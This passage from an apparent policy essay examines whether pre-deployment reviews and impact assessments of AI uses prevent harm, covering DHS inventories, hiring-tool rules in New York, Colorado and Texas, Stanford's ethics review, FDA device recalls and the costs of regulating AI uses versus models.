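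One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had used it since May 2025. Eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment, set up an appeal process or established a fail-safe. ICE had also begun using a language model to score job applicants' CVs while pre-deployment testing was still under way. OMB gave agencies until April to bring existing systems into compliance, but in these cases a review could no longer prevent harm that people had already suffered.

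DHS published its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the safeguard entries and had moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact. Other changes made the department harder to check. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had completed. ICE reclassified a number-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot. Its safeguard entries were also removed, although all of them had only been marked "in progress".

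ICE also retired the CV-scoring tool and an older system called Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people with pending immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026), immigration attorney Camille Mackler describes a serious fault in Hurricane Score's design. One input was how closely ICE already supervised the person, so someone placed under stricter supervision would get a higher score, which could justify supervising them more strictly still.

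A reviewer could have spotted this loop from a list of the inputs, without testing the software. Early review could therefore plausibly have reduced the harm from Hurricane Score. But the case is poor evidence that review did so, because ICE used the system for about seven years and FedScoop reports no official reason for its retirement.

Mackler also reports that the DHS inspector general found too little evidence that the department was following its own rules on testing and privacy. She concludes that testing had become a formality carried out alongside deployment. Although Mackler advocates stronger limits on immigration enforcement, the unfinished assessments in DHS's own inventory support her conclusion about testing.

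The department has since made exceptions easier. A directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. Critics object that the officer can waive the department's own bans indefinitely, without having to get independent review or tell Congress or the public.

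### When the ranking tool falls outside the rule

OMB lists employment decisions among the uses of AI it presumes to be high-impact. But in August 2026, the government's personnel office told agencies that using AI to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, examines the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI is not its principal basis.

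This works for an applicant whose file the official reads. Suppose 500 people apply for a post, a tool ranks them, and an official carefully reviews the top 20. The official makes an independent judgement about those 20, but the other 480 are in practice rejected on the ranking alone. An applicant whom the tool marked down for a gap in her CV would be among them, and the agency might never have assessed the tool. The tool would still be high-risk under the EU's rules, as noted earlier.

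The exemption also depends on having enough staff to review the AI's work properly. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department doubts the department can keep people in that role. If staff approve the AI's work with only a quick click, the agency will have neither assessed the tool beforehand nor properly reviewed its results.

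New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence decisions enough to be covered. Since July 2023, employers who use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions have needed an independent bias audit of the tool from within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human conclusions.

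The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. The audit also does not have to cover age, disability or gaps in employment, so it could miss the fault in the ranking tool.

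Compliance in the early months seems to have been very low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. However, outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that its tool is outside the definition.

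The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about such tools in about two years. Complaints are likely to be rare because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool ranked them.

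### What changed after Stanford's reviews

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review avoids much of this problem by withholding grant money until the review is complete. Researchers who want a grant from the university's main AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The institute first chooses proposals on their merits. At least two academics from different fields then read each chosen proposal and comment on the risks, and the review board either passes it or asks the researchers to respond.

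*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the board reviewed 41 proposals. The board sent back all six proposals for large grants and 10 of the 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It eventually supported every project, judging that each had suitable plans for reducing its risks.

Researchers on one large project proposed AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out. It also asked what would stop schools from using the system to replace teachers. The researchers promised to involve experts in educational equity, test the tutor with diverse groups, and design it for use with a teacher in the room.

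The result was weaker for a project on measuring stress at work. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. After several exchanges, the researchers promised to explain the sensors' privacy features in every paper they published about the design. That might influence other engineers, but it doesn't bind a company that later builds and sells a similar sensor. The board reviews research, and several decisions remained before anyone would wear a finished product.

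The panel's written comments are the best evidence of what it contributed. On 26 of the 35 seed grants, panellists identified a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This count does not depend on anyone's memory, although it does depend on the paper's own classification of the comments. In 18 of those 26 cases, however, the board passed the project without requiring a reply, so the researchers could ignore the risk.

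In a survey covering 23 of the 35 seed projects, 58 per cent of respondents felt that the review process had influenced the design of their project. If it influenced none of the other 12, the share falls to about 38 per cent. Interviews suggest that many of the changes were modest or still to come. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something concrete they had changed, including one who reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later.

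All these researchers knew that colleagues had designed the process, and some had applied for the grant partly because of it. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have made the same changes after an ordinary conversation. But counting only the changes that followed the panel's comments would miss the care a team took because it expected a review. One engineer told the interviewers that his team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel.

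The board had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation written mostly by people who run the process. The submission describes a project to predict which new chemicals are toxic. While answering the form's questions, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to design poisons, and the panel pressed them to take stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the board, which began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review led to work on new guidance, but it did not necessarily make the tool safer.

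### Do the forms help people see risks?

Few organisations have a panel like Stanford's. Many rely on a questionnaire that staff complete themselves, and its value depends largely on whether answering it helps them notice anything new. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested three such questionnaires, from the Canadian government, a US federal council and Microsoft, on 38 students in a university course on AI and society.

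Small teams of students spent part of an 80-minute class assessing an imaginary video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the others assessed one that interviewed job applicants. Each student played a scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users, and answered the same questions before and after the assessment.

Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Average concern about such AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some students also mentioned harms that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the product.

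The forms clearly directed the students' attention. Five students listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which included a question about it. Several students became worried about children after using the American form, the only one with a question about them. A good question can therefore help a team notice a risk it has missed, but the team may still overlook risks that the form leaves out.

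These results are only suggestive. The sample was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They had no comparison group that discussed the chatbot for the same time without a form, so the discussion itself, rather than the form, may have changed the students' minds. The students also had no budget to protect or launch date to meet, and they never had to alter a real product.

Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot had more trouble, especially with the Canadian form. On that form they had to say what the system would be used for, which they could not know. One student said the form seemed to suit someone both building a model and applying it to a particular field. This supports using such assessments for applications, where the setting is known. It also suggests that legislators cannot expect a useful answer if they send the same questionnaire to the developer of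 a general-purpose model.

### When a company can ignore the answer

Axon's ethics board shows that a review can change a company's plans, and that the company can later ignore its reviewers. In 2019, the board advised the Taser manufacturer not to put face recognition on its police body cameras, and Axon agreed. The review may well have prevented harm, because officers could not misidentify suspects using a feature the cameras didn't have.

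In 2022, a majority of Axon's ethics board voted against a small trial of Taser-armed drones with the police. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to put the drones in schools, which led most of the board to resign. The company paused the project within days. It is hard to say how much the review contributed to the pause. The vote did not stop Axon from announcing the plan, but the members had studied the drones closely and could explain their objections when they resigned, which gave the public criticism more weight.

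### An assessment and the people it describes

Even a thorough assessment can misjudge which effects matter to people. Canada's immigration department uses AI to sort visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment with what applicants wrote online.

The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve the eligibility of some straightforward ones, but it cannot refuse anybody. An officer checks every application for other grounds of refusal without seeing the system's analysis, which should prevent the system from influencing a refusal directly. The system scored an impact level of two out of four ("moderate") on Canada's questionnaire, and the department described its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

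Outside reviewers from the National Research Council also examined the model. They praised its documentation and suggested trying more complex methods that might predict better. The department rejected this advice and kept its simple decision tree because officials could explain it more easily. Many supporters of ethical review would approve of that reason.

To learn the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums. They used software to group the posts by subject, then read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, about 5 per cent of the total. They found three gaps between the assessment and the applicants' accounts.

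First, applicants see only the outcome, although the department calls its system easy to interpret. One forum post described a man who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour stopover because of his finances, although he had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. People on the forum tried to work out the hidden standard by comparing cases.

Another gap is that the assessment describes one procedure for everyone, while applicants believed that their passport, country of residence or an existing American visa would affect how the department treated them.

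The last gap concerns time and is the most relevant to a system that sorts a queue. Applicants reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and did not know whether to apply again after a refusal. If the department approved her parents' visas in January, they would still miss the birth.

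These posts cannot show that the system caused any delay or refusal. People with problems are more likely to post, and waiting times depend on staffing and the number of applications as well as on sorting. The system may have shortened the average wait. The comparison does show that the assessment barely addressed the harm a triage system is most likely to cause. An assessment of the disability claims system described earlier would have the same flaw if assessors concentrated on final decisions and not on the months a wrongly sorted claimant spends waiting.

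Canada also publishes a register of its federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries from the register's first release in November 2025 and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use by government staff. Internal systems can still affect the public, for example when an official uses one to decide somebody's claim. The entries describe what a system does, who built it and what data it uses, but give much less detail about staff training, the judgements staff still make and how they handle uncertain results. The register helps people find out that a system exists, but they would need records of mistakes and complaints to find out whether it harms anyone.

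### Recalls of reviewed medical devices

Medicine has better records of what happens after a review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI devices that help doctors diagnose or treat patients before companies can sell them in the United States. For many devices, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually does not require a new trial on patients.

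*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no tests on patient data.

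The early recalls suggest that the FDA's review missed faults that soon became apparent in use. The difference in recalls between devices with and without clinical validation suggests that a more demanding review might have caught some of these faults. But publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so the type of company may explain part of the difference. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall may correct a software fault before any patient is hurt, and a device that misses tumours without anyone noticing may never be recalled.

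More importantly, every device in the study had passed a review. The study does not count devices that the FDA rejected, or that companies improved or abandoned because they expected a rejection. The figures therefore show how often something went wrong despite review, but not how often something would have gone wrong without review.

### A study that could measure the harm prevented

None of the studies described here compares how many people are harmed with and without a review. Researchers could start by keeping both the version of each system that the team submitted for review and the version it launched, and running them on the same past cases. Suppose the first version of a benefits system wrongly sends 400 of 10,000 simple claims to the slow queue, and the second sends 300. If the review led to the changes between the versions, it would have spared 100 claimants a long wait.

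This method would not measure the extra care a team takes because it knows a review is coming, or the effect of stopping a system altogether. To include both, a government could randomly assign planned systems to an independent review or to ordinary internal checks, and tell each team its assignment at the start. Independent auditors would later look for the same kinds of errors in both groups. If a review stopped a system, the auditors would count the errors of the officials who did the work instead, because people also misplace claims and reject good applicants.

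Such a trial would need many systems, because error rates differ for reasons unrelated to review. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

16 × (typical spread in error rates ÷ difference to be detected)²

If the standard deviation of error rates across systems is two percentage points, and review reduces the error rate by one point, a trial would need 16 × 2², or 64, systems in each group and 128 in all. Only about 57 of the systems on Canada's register are for anything other than internal use, so several governments would probably have to combine their results. Before the trial began, they would also have to agree on what counts as an error, and include long waits as well as wrong decisions.

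## Which approach costs more, and who pays

A review that prevents some harm may still cost more than it is worth. Each side of the debate thinks the other's rules cost more. Perault argues that duties on models make it harder for small companies to build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can be more burdensome, because they cover every business that adopts AI, not only the few that develop it.

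Both claims can be true. If a rule on models cost each of ten developers $20 million a year, and a rule on uses cost each of 200,000 businesses $5,000 a year, the rule on uses would cost $1 billion in total, five times as much as the rule on models. But paying $20 million would put most start-ups out of business, while few employers would close over $5,000. Legislators can spare small developers by setting a high threshold, as California did in the vetoed SB 1047 and its successor, so Perault's objection is strongest against duties that apply to models of every size.

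Rules on uses can also hurt developers indirectly, since businesses may buy less AI to avoid the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mostly when many people experiment with it. If each new use needs an assessment, senior managers will probably decide which uses to allow, and an employee with a good idea may not bother to ask for permission.

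### A job advert on social media

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, the Texas bill under which an employer who drafted a job description with AI might have needed an impact assessment. They think that simply posting the advert on social media might have had the same result. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The platform's software chooses which users see the advert.
2. People who never see it are unlikely to apply, so the choice affects their access to a job.
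3. The bill called any decision with a material effect on access to an "employment opportunity" a consequential decision.
4. Software that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision was high-risk.
5. A business that deployed high-risk software had to assess it every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* did not settle which decision counts at the fourth step. The bill required a substantial factor to weigh more heavily than any other. If the decision is who sees the advert, the software is the only factor, and so a substantial one. If the decision is whom to hire, the employer gives no weight to the platform's choice, and the software is not high-risk.

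Other parts of the bill weaken the example. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business, but the bill exempted small businesses under the federal definition, which in some industries includes companies with hundreds of employees. A court might also have decided that the platform, not the employer, was deploying the software. The bill also defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, so it is unclear whether job applicants counted as consumers.

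Ball and Ramakrishnan call their reading only conceivable, and that uncertainty is itself expensive, because a cautious lawyer might tell a company with 2,000 employees to write the assessment anyway. The bill's list of exempt technologies, such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers, would not have reassured that lawyer. A listed tool lost its exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which was also the test for being high-risk.

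Narrower wording solves most of this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, excludes from its definition of a consequential decision both advertising and marketing and tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review. An employer could write and post a job advert without any duty under that law, but software that ranks the applicants would still be covered. The exclusion also means that if a platform shows an engineering job mostly to men, only discrimination law applies, and the women who never saw the advert get no rejection letter that might make them suspect discrimination.

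Texas's HB 1709 borrowed heavily from Colorado's earlier AI law, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. The version Texas passed in 2025 dropped the mandatory assessments, and Colorado did the same a year later.

### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

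Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. At a special session that August, a Senate committee shelved a bill to repeal the act and affirm that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a business uses, a position close to Chisholm's. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB 25B-004* (2025) instead moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. xAI claimed that the act compelled speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied equal protection of the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Three days later, at the request of both xAI and the state, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) barred the attorney general from enforcing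 the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it could delay enforcement of the new law too.

Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The House had passed it by 57 votes to 6, and its sponsors said it would protect people from discrimination "while fostering a strong business environment", according to the Colorado House Democrats. The new law removes the 2024 act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators gave up the 2024 act's protections because of a forecast of its costs. Since the act never applied to anyone, nobody can now measure what it would have cost or how well it would have protected people.

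In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy and civil-rights group, objects to the loss of these safeguards. It also criticises the new law for exempting many of the organisations likely to use such systems and for giving individuals no right to sue under it.

At the Senate committee's hearing, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability-rights coalition supported the bill, while Consumer Reports and the workers' rights group Towards Justice asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). None of the listed witnesses opposed the bill outright. The summary doesn't give their reasons, but some of them may have preferred a weaker law that takes effect to a stronger one that a court had just put on hold.

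### What a rejected applicant gets

Suppose the ranking tool rejects a Colorado applicant because of the gap in her work history. Under SB 26-189, the employer must give notice that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how she can ask for more information. She may correct factual errors in her data and ask for the decision to be reconsidered, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with authority to change it.

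She will now at least learn that software ranked her. The right to correct errors doesn't help her, because the gap is real and the law does not let her correct the tool's score. A human reviewer might help, unless the employer can argue that reviewing hundreds of rejections is commercially unreasonable. But SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to check in advance whether the tool misjudges most people with gaps. The law moves part of the work from the employer to her, because the employer no longer has to look for a pattern across all applicants and she has to read a notice and complain about her own case.

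Lawyers disagree about how much employers will save. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the new law as significantly narrower than the old act. Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), thinks it may apply to more systems, because it covers those whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, while the old act required a substantial factor. Under the new law, developers and deployers also share liability for discrimination according to fault, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing and assessing their systems so they can defend themselves in court.

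Small employers may gain least from the change. The 2024 act already exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but exempt a business that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and doesn't earn most of its revenue from selling or sharing data.

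The details were still in dispute this autumn. One draft rule presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's output and the outcome matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption would apply even when a reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, but it has to keep that evidence. EPIC complained in the same week that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

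### Why Europe delayed one set of duties

The European Union kept its impact assessments but postponed them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to December 2027, and moved the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

The official reason was that the technical standards, due in 2025, were not ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows the finished standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to guess, and may have to pay to redo the work if it guesses wrong. Providers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. There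 are also far fewer of these providers to consult.

Digital-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the delay as part of a wider retreat from protecting people's rights. The Act's transitional rules support their case well, because they generally exempt a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore escape for years duties that would have applied to it under the original timetable. The missing standards justify a delay, but they don't justify continuing to exempt tools sold during it once the standards exist.

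### What the estimates measure

Most published figures for the cost of regulating uses are forecasts made before the rules applied. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the costs for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. A supporting study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS worked on, estimated what a company would pay to set up a quality-management system, the internal procedures for keeping its products compliant. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, then published a much higher figure for small businesses.

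| Who produced it | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Provider's compliance work on one system | €6,000–7,000 |
| European Commission | Checking that the system complies | €3,000–7,500 |
| European Commission | Human oversight by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Study for the Commission | New quality-management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Center for Data Innovation | Small company with €10 million turnover and one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |

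The costs in the Commission's first two figures add between 5 and 9 per cent to the price of the system. The Center for Data Innovation's total consists mostly of the cost of a new quality-management system. CEPS replied that many companies already have one and would therefore pay much less. The two sides differed less over prices than over which companies they were describing.

These figures also weaken the claim that rules on models, rather than rules on uses, overburden small developers. A €193,000 quality-management system would take almost 10 per cent of a year's sales from a company that sells €2 million, and about 0.01 per cent from one that sells €2 billion. A small company that builds a hiring tool would face this cost under a rule on uses, even if it had never trained a general-purpose model. The Act lets the smallest companies run a simpler version, which reduces the problem but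 doesn't remove it.

No figures are available for what Colorado's rules will cost businesses. Crenshaw complains that the state's Department of Law has published no quantitative analysis of these costs. Anyone may request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a draft's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison does not provide cost figures either, since it relies on how many businesses each kind of rule covers, not on what those businesses spend.

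In a fiscal note, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) estimates that SB 26-189 will cost the state government $56,286 in its first budget year and nothing extra in the next. Most of that pays for four-tenths of a post in the Department of Law, although only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The law costs taxpayers little partly because the state plans so little additional enforcement.

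### Who pays when nobody checks

Doing without a rule also has a cost, which usually appears in nobody's budget.

| Approach | Developers | Businesses and agencies that use AI | Taxpayers | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish misuse | Little, unless courts hold them partly responsible | Legal costs if someone sues | Investigators and courts | Bear the loss unless they win compensation |
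| Review uses beforehand | Documentation for customers | Assessments and delays | Regulators, and reviews of the government's own systems | Bear whatever the review misses |
| Notice and appeal | Documentation for customers | Notices, records and human reviewers | Enforcement | Have to spot the problem and appeal |
| Rules on frontier models or companies | Testing, security and reports | Possibly higher prices | Expert regulators | Still bear harms that arise in a particular use |

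The faulty benefits software described earlier underpays 50,000 people by $4 a month. Over 16 months, the length of Europe's delay for such uses, each claimant loses $64 and the government keeps $3.2 million. If a review costs $15,000, reviews would save claimants more than they cost if one in 213 caught a fault of this size. But the agency would pay for the reviews and lose the money it had been keeping by mistake, so it has little financial reason to do them.

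The same review would cost an employer with 40 applicants a year $375 per applicant, which is poor value. Cost is therefore a better argument for matching the review to the number of people affected and how badly an error would hurt them than for dropping review altogether. The calculation is different for frontier models, because one successful attack on a region's hospitals could cost more than many years of testing. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such an attack is, or of how far testing would reduce the risk.

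### Data that could settle the dispute

Researchers could use California's revenue threshold to measure the effect on adoption, by comparing businesses with revenue just below $28 million with those just above it and leaving out any that the other two tests bring under the rules. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the larger businesses adopted fewer hiring tools after 1 January 2027, the new rules would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need figures from before that date, because the rest of California's privacy law already applies above the same threshold.

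Anyone comparing total costs would also need to know how many hours companies, including model developers in the EU, spend on each duty, and how much of that work they would have done anyway. An employer that already tests its tools because it fears discrimination claims pays little extra when a law requires the test.

The benefits are harder to count, but Colorado could begin to measure them. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on how many companies received time to correct a violation. The law does not require the report to include how many applicants requested a human review, or how many of them the reviewer then accepted. Employers must keep compliance records for three years, so the state could collect at least some of these numbers. If reviewers reversed one rejection in ten, the tools would be making many mistakes that an earlier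 check might have prevented. If they reversed almost none, either the tools would be working well or the reviewers would be approving whatever the software had decided. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the files to find out which.
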